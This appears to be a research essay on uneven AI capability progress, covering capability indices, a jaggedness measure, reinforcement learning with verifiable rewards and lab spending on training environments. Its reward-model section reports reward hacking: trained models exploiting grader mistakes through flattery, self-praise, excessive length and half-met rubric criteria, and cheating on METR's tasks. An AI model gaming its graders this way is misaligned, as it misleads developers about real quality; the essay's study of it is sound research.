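A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. If one was tested only on old benchmarks and the other only on new ones, models tested on both provide the link. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

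Epoch also calculates separate indices for particular domains. For mathematics, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. Like the cybersecurity index, the mathematics index can't show whether mathematics has advanced faster than other domains, as Epoch warns.

To see why, suppose the steep imaginary benchmark tests mathematics, the shallow one tests vision, and general ability rises from 140 to 150. The odds of a correct answer then rise 55-fold in mathematics but only 2.7-fold in vision. Both domain indices still rise by ten points, because the general index already accounts for this difference by giving the mathematics benchmark a steeper slope.

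The general index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that many new reasoning benchmarks appeared in 2024, around when reasoning models did. The index may therefore have come to favour what the new models did best, which would explain some of the acceleration that Ho and colleagues found that year. If so, some of the apparent speed-up in general progress was fast progress in the leading domains.

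### How much a single ability explains

A single index can work because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding benchmark therefore predicts how models rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics benchmark does.

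Principal component analysis measures this agreement in another way. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum captured about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. Epoch filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have strengthened the pattern.

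Analyses with fewer benchmarks found that a single factor explained a larger share of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% across 12 benchmarks. These figures depend on which tests are included. Zhu's main analysis left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it, so a weakness in vision could not have lowered the 79.4%.

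Some of the agreement comes from the passage of time. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, because the later one is better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if they measure unrelated skills that developers improved over the same years. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models, but 77% after correcting for release date. In Zhu's data, a similar correction lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was wide enough that the share may not have fallen.

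Model size can have the same effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed an earlier collection of models and concluded that the main factor in their scores was probably a proxy for size. A large common component remains after Krakauer's and Zhu's corrections for date, so the shared ability isn't only a time trend, but it is smaller than the raw correlations suggest.

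Domains can advance at different speeds even when their scores are perfectly correlated. Suppose three generations of models score 10%, 50% and 90% in mathematics, and 10%, 12% and 14% in vision. The correlation is exactly 1, and a single component explains all the variance, yet mathematics gained 80 points and vision gained four. High correlations are good evidence that the same models lead in most domains, but they are compatible with any amount of unevenness between domains.

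### "Claudiness" and two explanations of general ability

Epoch's second component was much weaker than the first and only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of agents, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative weights on Video-MME, the ball-and-ramp test VPCT and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on it, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest. Epoch called it "Claudiness", by which it meant being good at agentic tasks but relatively weak in vision and advanced mathematics.

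Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image benchmark GeoBench, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

Epoch offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves performance everywhere. In the "contingent" explanation, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, which developers do because customers want models that can do many things. Both explanations would produce much the same benchmark scores.

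The difference matters for domains that lag. If the deep reading is right, progress in coding and mathematics should eventually bring better perception with it, whereas under the contingent reading each gap will close only when a developer invests in closing it. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 later did well on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but the gain could have come from general ability or from extra work on mathematics.

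Epoch suggests a better test, which is to find a benchmark unlike anything in the training data and see whether scores on it follow the general component. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to being such a benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra's sudden jump on its unfamiliar games fits the deep reading, unless OpenAI had trained the model on similar games.

Zhu tested whether several factors predict scores better than one. For each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors predicted better than the average with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with others. Models therefore seem to have some separate strengths, but accounting for them adds little to the predictions from a single index.

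### Four abilities and several human levels

A single scale works less well when people are included. Most people score almost perfectly on VPCT, while people without training in the subject score close to chance on GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* attributes jaggedness to this mismatch. One common ability summarises people fairly well and another summarises models, but the two are only loosely related. People would also be jagged by a bat's standards, because they see very well but echolocate very poorly.

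In September 2026, an extension of the ECI replaced the single ability with four. Each benchmark depends on a different mix of them, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The extension also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. The table shows where the best models stood in late August 2026 and when they would reach higher human levels if recent trends continued.

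| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with an expert by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
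| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown | None |

The last row has no comparison because nobody had run the benchmarks that define this ability on a recent leading model. The lead in science also means less than it seems to, because the science benchmarks test knowledge of a whole field more than the ability to do research in it.

The statistical model is based on only 6% of the possible scores, an average of about six per test-taker. To get stable results, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new AI model in a family is probably better than the last. Without the second assumption, repeated runs of the calculation produced different versions of the four abilities.

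With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the abilities, but four placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four, the best models were still below the average person in Fluid Intelligence and were about to pass every human group in Agentic Capabilities. The data therefore can't show how far either ability is from human level, and the forecast dates could be wrong by months or years. The forecasts also predate GPT-6 Astra.

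Even if the forecasts are right, capability profiles may stay uneven. Models could match experts in Fluid Intelligence in 2027 and still have as large a gap between that ability and their scientific ability as before, because their scientific ability would also have kept rising.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a direct measure of unevenness. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, first express a model's score on each task in human standard deviations:

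*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the standard deviation of the human scores. A *z* of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group. To keep extreme results from dominating, they suggest limiting *z* to a range such as −3 to 3. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of the model's *z* values:

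*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of zero. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2025 AIME mathematics exam and the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Humans averaged 6.24 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The last row of the table adds an imaginary model with perfect scores.

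| Model | AIME score | Mathematics *z* | ARC-AGI score | Visual reasoning *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two Gemini models, and Morris and colleagues conclude that the profile became smoother. Visual reasoning did improve a great deal. But Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics, where answering all 15 exam questions correctly gives a *z* of only 2.50, so the limit of 3 is never reached. Once a model has a perfect mathematics score, any gain in visual reasoning lowers the index, even if the model's mathematical ability is improving faster.

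Whether the gap narrowed also depends on the unit of measurement. Visual reasoning gained more than the other task in percentage points (34 compared with 7) and in odds (4.3-fold compared with 2.6-fold). But Gemini 3 Pro made 58% fewer errors than its predecessor on each task, so the two improved equally by that measure.

Adding one more task can reverse the result. Suppose the profile included a household chore for a robot, on which both models were at the lower limit of −3. The index would then rise from 2.05 to 2.19, because the scores for mathematics and visual reasoning both moved further from the score for the chore. Morris and colleagues present their two tasks only as an example and think frameworks with ten to twenty broad abilities are well suited to the purpose. A longer list would make the index less sensitive to any one task, but someone would still have to decide what belongs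 on it.

The results also depend on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from strong mathematics students, while the ARC-AGI average comes from a broader group. If the AIME average came from ordinary adults instead, the models' *z* on the exam would be higher and both profiles would look more jagged.

### Similar companies, uneven domains

Reports that AI models are "converging" often refer to shrinking gaps between different companies' models. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* quotes Stanford HAI's description of leading models as "nearly indistinguishable" in performance. On their original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so that gap equals about four months of progress.

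Different companies' AI systems can become equally capable while the gaps between domains stay the same. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that the systems had similar relative strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels of ability. Memory for facts, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems. Planning actions and understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight were among the weakest. If every company trains on similar data and neglects the same skills, customers will find the same gaps in every company's systems.

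Specialisation would have the opposite effect. If one company's models led in coding and another's in vision, the record scores could become more even while each company's models stayed lopsided. Customers would benefit from this only if they could switch between models rather than needing a single one for a whole job.

### The case for narrowing

The clearest evidence that a gap has closed comes from asking the same kind of question in words and in pictures. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemini models on algebra problems about balanced scales, with 39 questions described in text and 39 shown as images. A third test had 49 questions, each asking what was missing from a picture.

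| Gemini model | Algebra in text | Algebra in images | Missing part of a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% | 53% |
| 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 55% |
| 2.5 Flash | 87% | 69% | 53% |
| 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% | 63% |
| 3.0 Flash | 95% | 92% | 69% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% | 80% |

The gap between scores on the text and image versions first widened from 15 points to 33, then closed. Both scores ended at 38 of 39, too close to the maximum to show whether one version is still harder. But this ceiling doesn't fully explain why the gap closed. Both versions use the same kind of algebra, so a model that does equally well on both can evidently read these diagrams. The image score rose by 28 points between the 2.5 and 3.1 Pro models.

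Models improved much more slowly at finding the missing part of a picture. From the first model to the last, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.4-fold on this test and more than 40-fold on both algebra tests. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe this kind of perception as largely stagnant and suspect that the models' architecture limits it. That looks too pessimistic given their own results, since the last two models in the table each scored at least six points higher than the one before.

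Comparisons with people also suggest that capability gaps are narrowing, as models now lack fewer of the skills that most people take for granted. In the same study, the models of 2024 scored far above most people on verbal tests, but all but one scored below the first percentile in perceptual reasoning. Since then, the best models have roughly caught up with ordinary people on SimpleBench and passed them on ARC-AGI-2 and on OSWorld's short computer tasks.

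These comparisons can show that models have reached a given human level, but not that they have become equally capable across domains, because a test with a human baseline often stops measuring further progress soon after models pass that baseline.

### The case for widening

Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. The first component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The new variation seemed to separate hard reasoning from knowledge and routine problem-solving.

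This evidence is weak. The later period has only four models, and the best models by then scored above 90% on all four benchmarks, so the remaining differences may have been mostly noise. Correlations also tend to fall when the models in a sample are close in ability. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component's share stayed above 90%. Even a real fall in that share would show that models differed from one another in more ways, not that domains were moving apart.

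Rates of progress provide a stronger argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in 2024, mainly using measures of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If it didn't, the gap between these tasks and programming and mathematics must have grown. GDPval is an exception among tasks that people grade, but vision and factual recall improved more slowly than mathematics in 2026.

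A capability can get closer to human performance while falling further behind other capabilities, as clock reading did relative to mathematics between March and September 2026. The gap between the best model and people on clock reading shrank from about 40 points to 24, as the odds of a correct answer doubled. At the 2026 pace, the odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath would have risen fourfold over the same period.

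The gap between model and human performance is the more useful measure for deciding which tasks to give a model, and most of the gaps tested repeatedly have shrunk. To predict whether slower domains will catch up with mathematics, the fastest, it is more useful to compare them with mathematics directly. Perception showed no sign of catching up as of September 2026.

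## Why checkable answers speed up progress

The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Developers had trained them on large numbers of problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program could check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned a pretrained model into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no worked solutions for the model to copy.

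### One update, step by step

For each training question, the model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A program checks each answer against an answer key or, for code, a set of tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for correct formatting, doesn't affect the argument here.)

DeepSeek's method then compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in the update is

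*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write answers like the two correct ones and less likely to write answers like the other six. Other terms in the method limit how far the model can change in one update.

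A correct attempt gets more weight when fewer of the eight attempts succeed. If one were correct, its weight would be +2.65, and if seven were correct, each correct attempt would get +0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward credits every step of a correct attempt, including any wrong turns. But over many problems, useful habits such as checking a result appear more often in correct attempts, so training strengthens them. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length.

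R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a 19-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The training took 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At five minutes per attempt, a person would need more than 200 working years to grade them all.

### Which tasks suit this training

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a blog post about the essay, summarises the conditions: answers should be objectively right or wrong, checks should take seconds, and many should be able to run at once. The results should closely track real quality, and the reward should rank answers rather than only pass or fail them.

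Wei begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as sudoku. For training, though, the amount of work a check takes matters more than how it compares with the work of doing the task. Adding two long numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, but a computer can do either instantly, so it would make a good training task. People can also make a task checkable by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

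DeepSeek's choices illustrate these conditions. Its researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they were hard to grade, a problem that formal proof checkers have since eased. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports no large improvement there. DeepSeek did without Wei's last condition, graded rewards, and scored mathematics answers as 0 or 1. Graded rewards would still help when every attempt fails, since a program that passes six of ten tests could earn more than one that passes two.

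The model must also get some answers right at the start, a condition Wei's list omits. The table shows how often a group of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of groups would teach the model nothing.

Finally, developers need many problems of suitable difficulty, and some domains supply far more of them than others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected public training problems and removed duplicates, faulty items, and questions that were too easy or seemingly impossible. They kept 54,400 of about 162,000 mathematics problems but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. They filtered science more strictly because checking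 its open-ended answers required a language model, which made more mistakes than a program comparing numbers.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

If checkable rewards matter this much, progress should have sped up when developers began using them heavily. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this on four measures: its general index of ability, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well the curves predicted later ones.

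Three of the four measures accelerated. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit those three best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the general index, while other models gain six.

WeirdML was the exception to this speed-up, as a single straight line fitted its progress best. The benchmark asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their training at such restricted conditions. A program can score WeirdML, so if Epoch is right, checkable answers speed up progress only when developers also train on similar tasks.

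Progress on WeirdML was fast, even without acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, estimates that the time horizon doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It rose from 1.9 to 6.2 hours in the three months to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. After that, it doubled about every six and a half months. These figures suggest that progress jumped once when reasoning models arrived but did not follow a faster trend afterwards. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change in the trend.

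The three accelerating measures fit the theory that checkable rewards sped up progress, but they don't prove it, partly because they mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers began letting models use much more computation per answer at about the same time. The two changes are hard to separate because reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to use longer reasoning.

The timing is also imprecise. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration in the general index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. Either the method can't date the change to within a few months, or something else was already speeding up progress.

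### What mathematics training does for other domains

Training experiments provide better evidence about causes because researchers can start from one model and change only the training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. They trained one version with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the other to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

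| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both raised the mathematics and science scores. Reinforcement learning also improved coding and preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, while imitation made the model worse at both.

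A later study found less consistent benefits. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model on mathematics problems from Huan's study. Its coding score rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, but its instruction-following score fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. Qwen's score on a test of using software tools fell by eight points, while Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same problems, gained nine. Gemma's science score fell slightly. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its coding scores and, more surprisingly, its score on the AIME mathematics test, from 33.1% to 46.2%.

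Some of the apparent transfer may only be better formatting. On ACPBench, a test of planning, scores after mathematics training were similar in the two studies, at 65.4% and 66.1%. But for the same model before that training, Huan and colleagues measured 10.7%, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3%. The difference probably comes from how each team posed the questions or read the answers. A model that learns to state its answer clearly can gain many points without getting better at planning.

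Transfer also depends on the domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on 3,000 problems from one of six domains and tested them on all six. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved mainly with training on problems of the same kind. The researchers suspect that models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any practice in reasoning helped them use it. Even in those three domains, performance on harder tests improved less with training from other domains. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore likely to help coding and science somewhat, but developers can't count on it to improve performance in other domains.

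### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

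For example, suppose an untrained model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises its success on A to 90% but eliminates the unusual approach that solved B. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

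Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. When Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems, they usually found at least one with valid reasoning. Imitating a stronger model increased the range of problems a model could solve, so the limit they found applied to reinforcement learning in particular.

Later experiments found exceptions. Cheng, Hao and colleagues reproduced the crossover on AIME at 64 attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model, but not with a 32-billion-parameter one. On a synthetic logic puzzle, training enabled models of both sizes to solve a wider range of problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that mathematics training improved Qwen's score on BoxNet, a task it had rarely solved before. The score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

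Many of the differences at 1,024 attempts are small. After training, the same Qwen model fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 76.7% to 83.3% on the 2025 exam. Each year's set has 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. On GPQA Diamond, the untrained model reached 100%, but random guessing would too, because the questions are multiple-choice.

Even a clear rise at 1,024 attempts wouldn't prove that a model had learned something new. The model might already have used a method once in 100,000 attempts, and training might have raised that to once in 100. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats many-attempt scores as a useful but imperfect measure of what a model can do.

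In chess, researchers can measure how likely a model is to choose each move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the model's preference for correct moves it already favored. On hard ones, it could make the model choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, though it also made some wrong moves more likely.

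Greater reliability is probably the main effect, though not the only one, especially in familiar domains. It matters a great deal in practice because most benchmarks and users give a model one attempt. None of these experiments trained a frontier model, so they can't show how much more a developer might achieve with far more computation.

### Rewards without an answer key

Developers would like to train models the same way on medical advice, writing and other work that a program can't grade. One approach is to train a reward model to predict which of two answers people, or another model, would prefer. Another is to have a language model check each answer against a rubric. Both produce a number that can replace the 0 or 1 in the update.

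In DeepSeek's final training stage for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, reward models graded answers to general questions. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpful answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose by less than two points. AlpacaEval also uses a model as its grader, so some of the gain may reflect preferences the two graders share. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the researchers used these rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer use could lead the model to exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

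In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent improvement was reward hacking. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to apply the rubrics. Three frontier models then reviewed the criteria the grader had newly marked as met.

The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields. A typical grading error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The reviewers can be wrong too, but HealthBench gave similar results. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best score early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one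 trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

Even with a better grader, strong models that judged the answers without a rubric preferred the ones the model gave before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded including particular points, and a model can include them all and still give a worse answer.

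*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as other ways to exploit a model grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each update, so that an answer written to a fixed template is rewarded less reliably. Models can also exploit programs that check answers, as the cheating on METR's tasks showed. But a model grader has many more weaknesses, and a developer may not notice that training has stopped helping, because the reward keeps rising.

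### Whether text explains the gap instead

Mathematics and coding might also have advanced quickly because the web contains so much of both. DeepSeek's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and the company says this helped its model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models pretrained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. They found the same pattern with a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

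A large supply of text can't fully explain why some domains progress faster than others. R1-Zero's 19-fold gain on AIME came after pretraining had ended. Factual recall depends heavily on pretraining text, yet it gained far less from reasoning models than mathematics did.

Logic puzzles allow a more direct test because pretraining text probably contains few of them, while a program can generate and check as many as a developer wants. Cheng, Hao and colleagues included such puzzles when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six domains. The model scored 39.4% on new puzzles of the same kind, while three similar models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. Practice on problems with checkable answers can therefore make up for a shortage of pretraining text, at least for a narrow skill.

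Reinforcement learning did much less for ARC-AGI's coloured grids. The same model had also trained on those but scored only 3.3%, and a version with 32 billion parameters scored 7.6%. The most likely reason is that the models solved too few grids at the start to learn much from the rewards. It therefore seems that pretraining on text supplies the first successes and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards makes them more common.

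On GDPval, models improved at producing professional documents at least as fast as they improved at mathematics, even though people grade the documents. Neither explanation easily accounts for this. Better coding may have helped models produce spreadsheets and presentations, and developers may have trained them on similar office tasks using rubrics. Developers haven't published enough about training to show how much either contributed.

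## What laboratories and customers pay for

Spending may explain why AI improved so quickly at producing professional documents, even though people have to grade them. When AI companies choose where to spend on data, training and staff, they have good reason to favour skills that customers pay for and skills that speed up their own research. If that spending raises scores, the domains customers pay for should advance fastest.

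### Heavy use and heavy spending

Most people don't use chatbots for programming. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's summary of the study.

Claude's users write more code. The Decoder reports that coding was still the top use in February 2026, at 35%. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat and office-work products by what Claude produced, and code and technical work made up only about a sixth. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since a question about a bug that Claude answers with an explanation counts as coding by topic but not by output. Programming was also moving out of chat. PPC Land reports that from August 2025 the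 share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, which other software uses to reach the model.

Coding matters more to revenue than these shares suggest. Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before its stock-market listing. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* reports that customers who pay by usage provided $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of the year. Users on its main business plan who did not use Claude Code, its coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much.

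That comparison is between average users and the heaviest ones, so it exaggerates the typical difference, and it doesn't give coding's share of revenue. But coding uses more computation. Anthropic found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, at least a 15-fold difference. Claude Code sessions also ran on Opus, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, 54% of the time, compared with 10% for chat and office work.

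Companies need new models to keep earning this revenue. Azhar (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Anthropic told investors that it organises its research priorities around business use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to speed up AI development. Better coding would serve both aims. But because a company writes an S-1 partly to attract investors, the filing is better evidence of Anthropic's public strategy than of how it divides its research budget.

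### Buying practice for models

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. They reported that mathematics and coding came first and that office workflows were growing quickly. One interviewee thought the mathematics part of the business might be shrinking.

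| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software work |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

Mathematics problems are cheap because most need only a known answer, not a simulated workplace. Office tasks cost more to set up, but one simulated workplace can support hundreds of them. A $300,000 copy of Slack used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

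At these prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks, not counting the cost of the environments. Training on even 500,000 of them would cost another $1.2 billion in computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. By choosing what to train on, a company therefore allocates far more money than it spends on the tasks.

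Actual spending on environments is uncertain. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was the largest buyer in coding and computer use but spent only tens of millions of dollars a year with specialist suppliers. This estimate may be consistent with the $1 billion figure, which was a plan and could have included other suppliers and domains. Companies also build environments themselves. The older market for data from human contractors was already large. SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, once one of the main suppliers, above $1.4 billion but does not break it down by domain.

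### Benchmarks in launch announcements

Launch announcements show which abilities companies want customers to notice. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in official reports up to August 2025. The table groups these benchmarks by the year the paper gives for each.

| Type of benchmark | 2023 or earlier | 2024 or 2025 |
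|---|---|---|
| Images and video | 6 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 5 |
| General knowledge | 3 | 4 |
| Programming | 1 | 6 |
| Reading and question answering | 2 | 1 |
| Commonsense | 1 | 0 |
| Tool use, factual accuracy, instructions and others | 2 | 11 |

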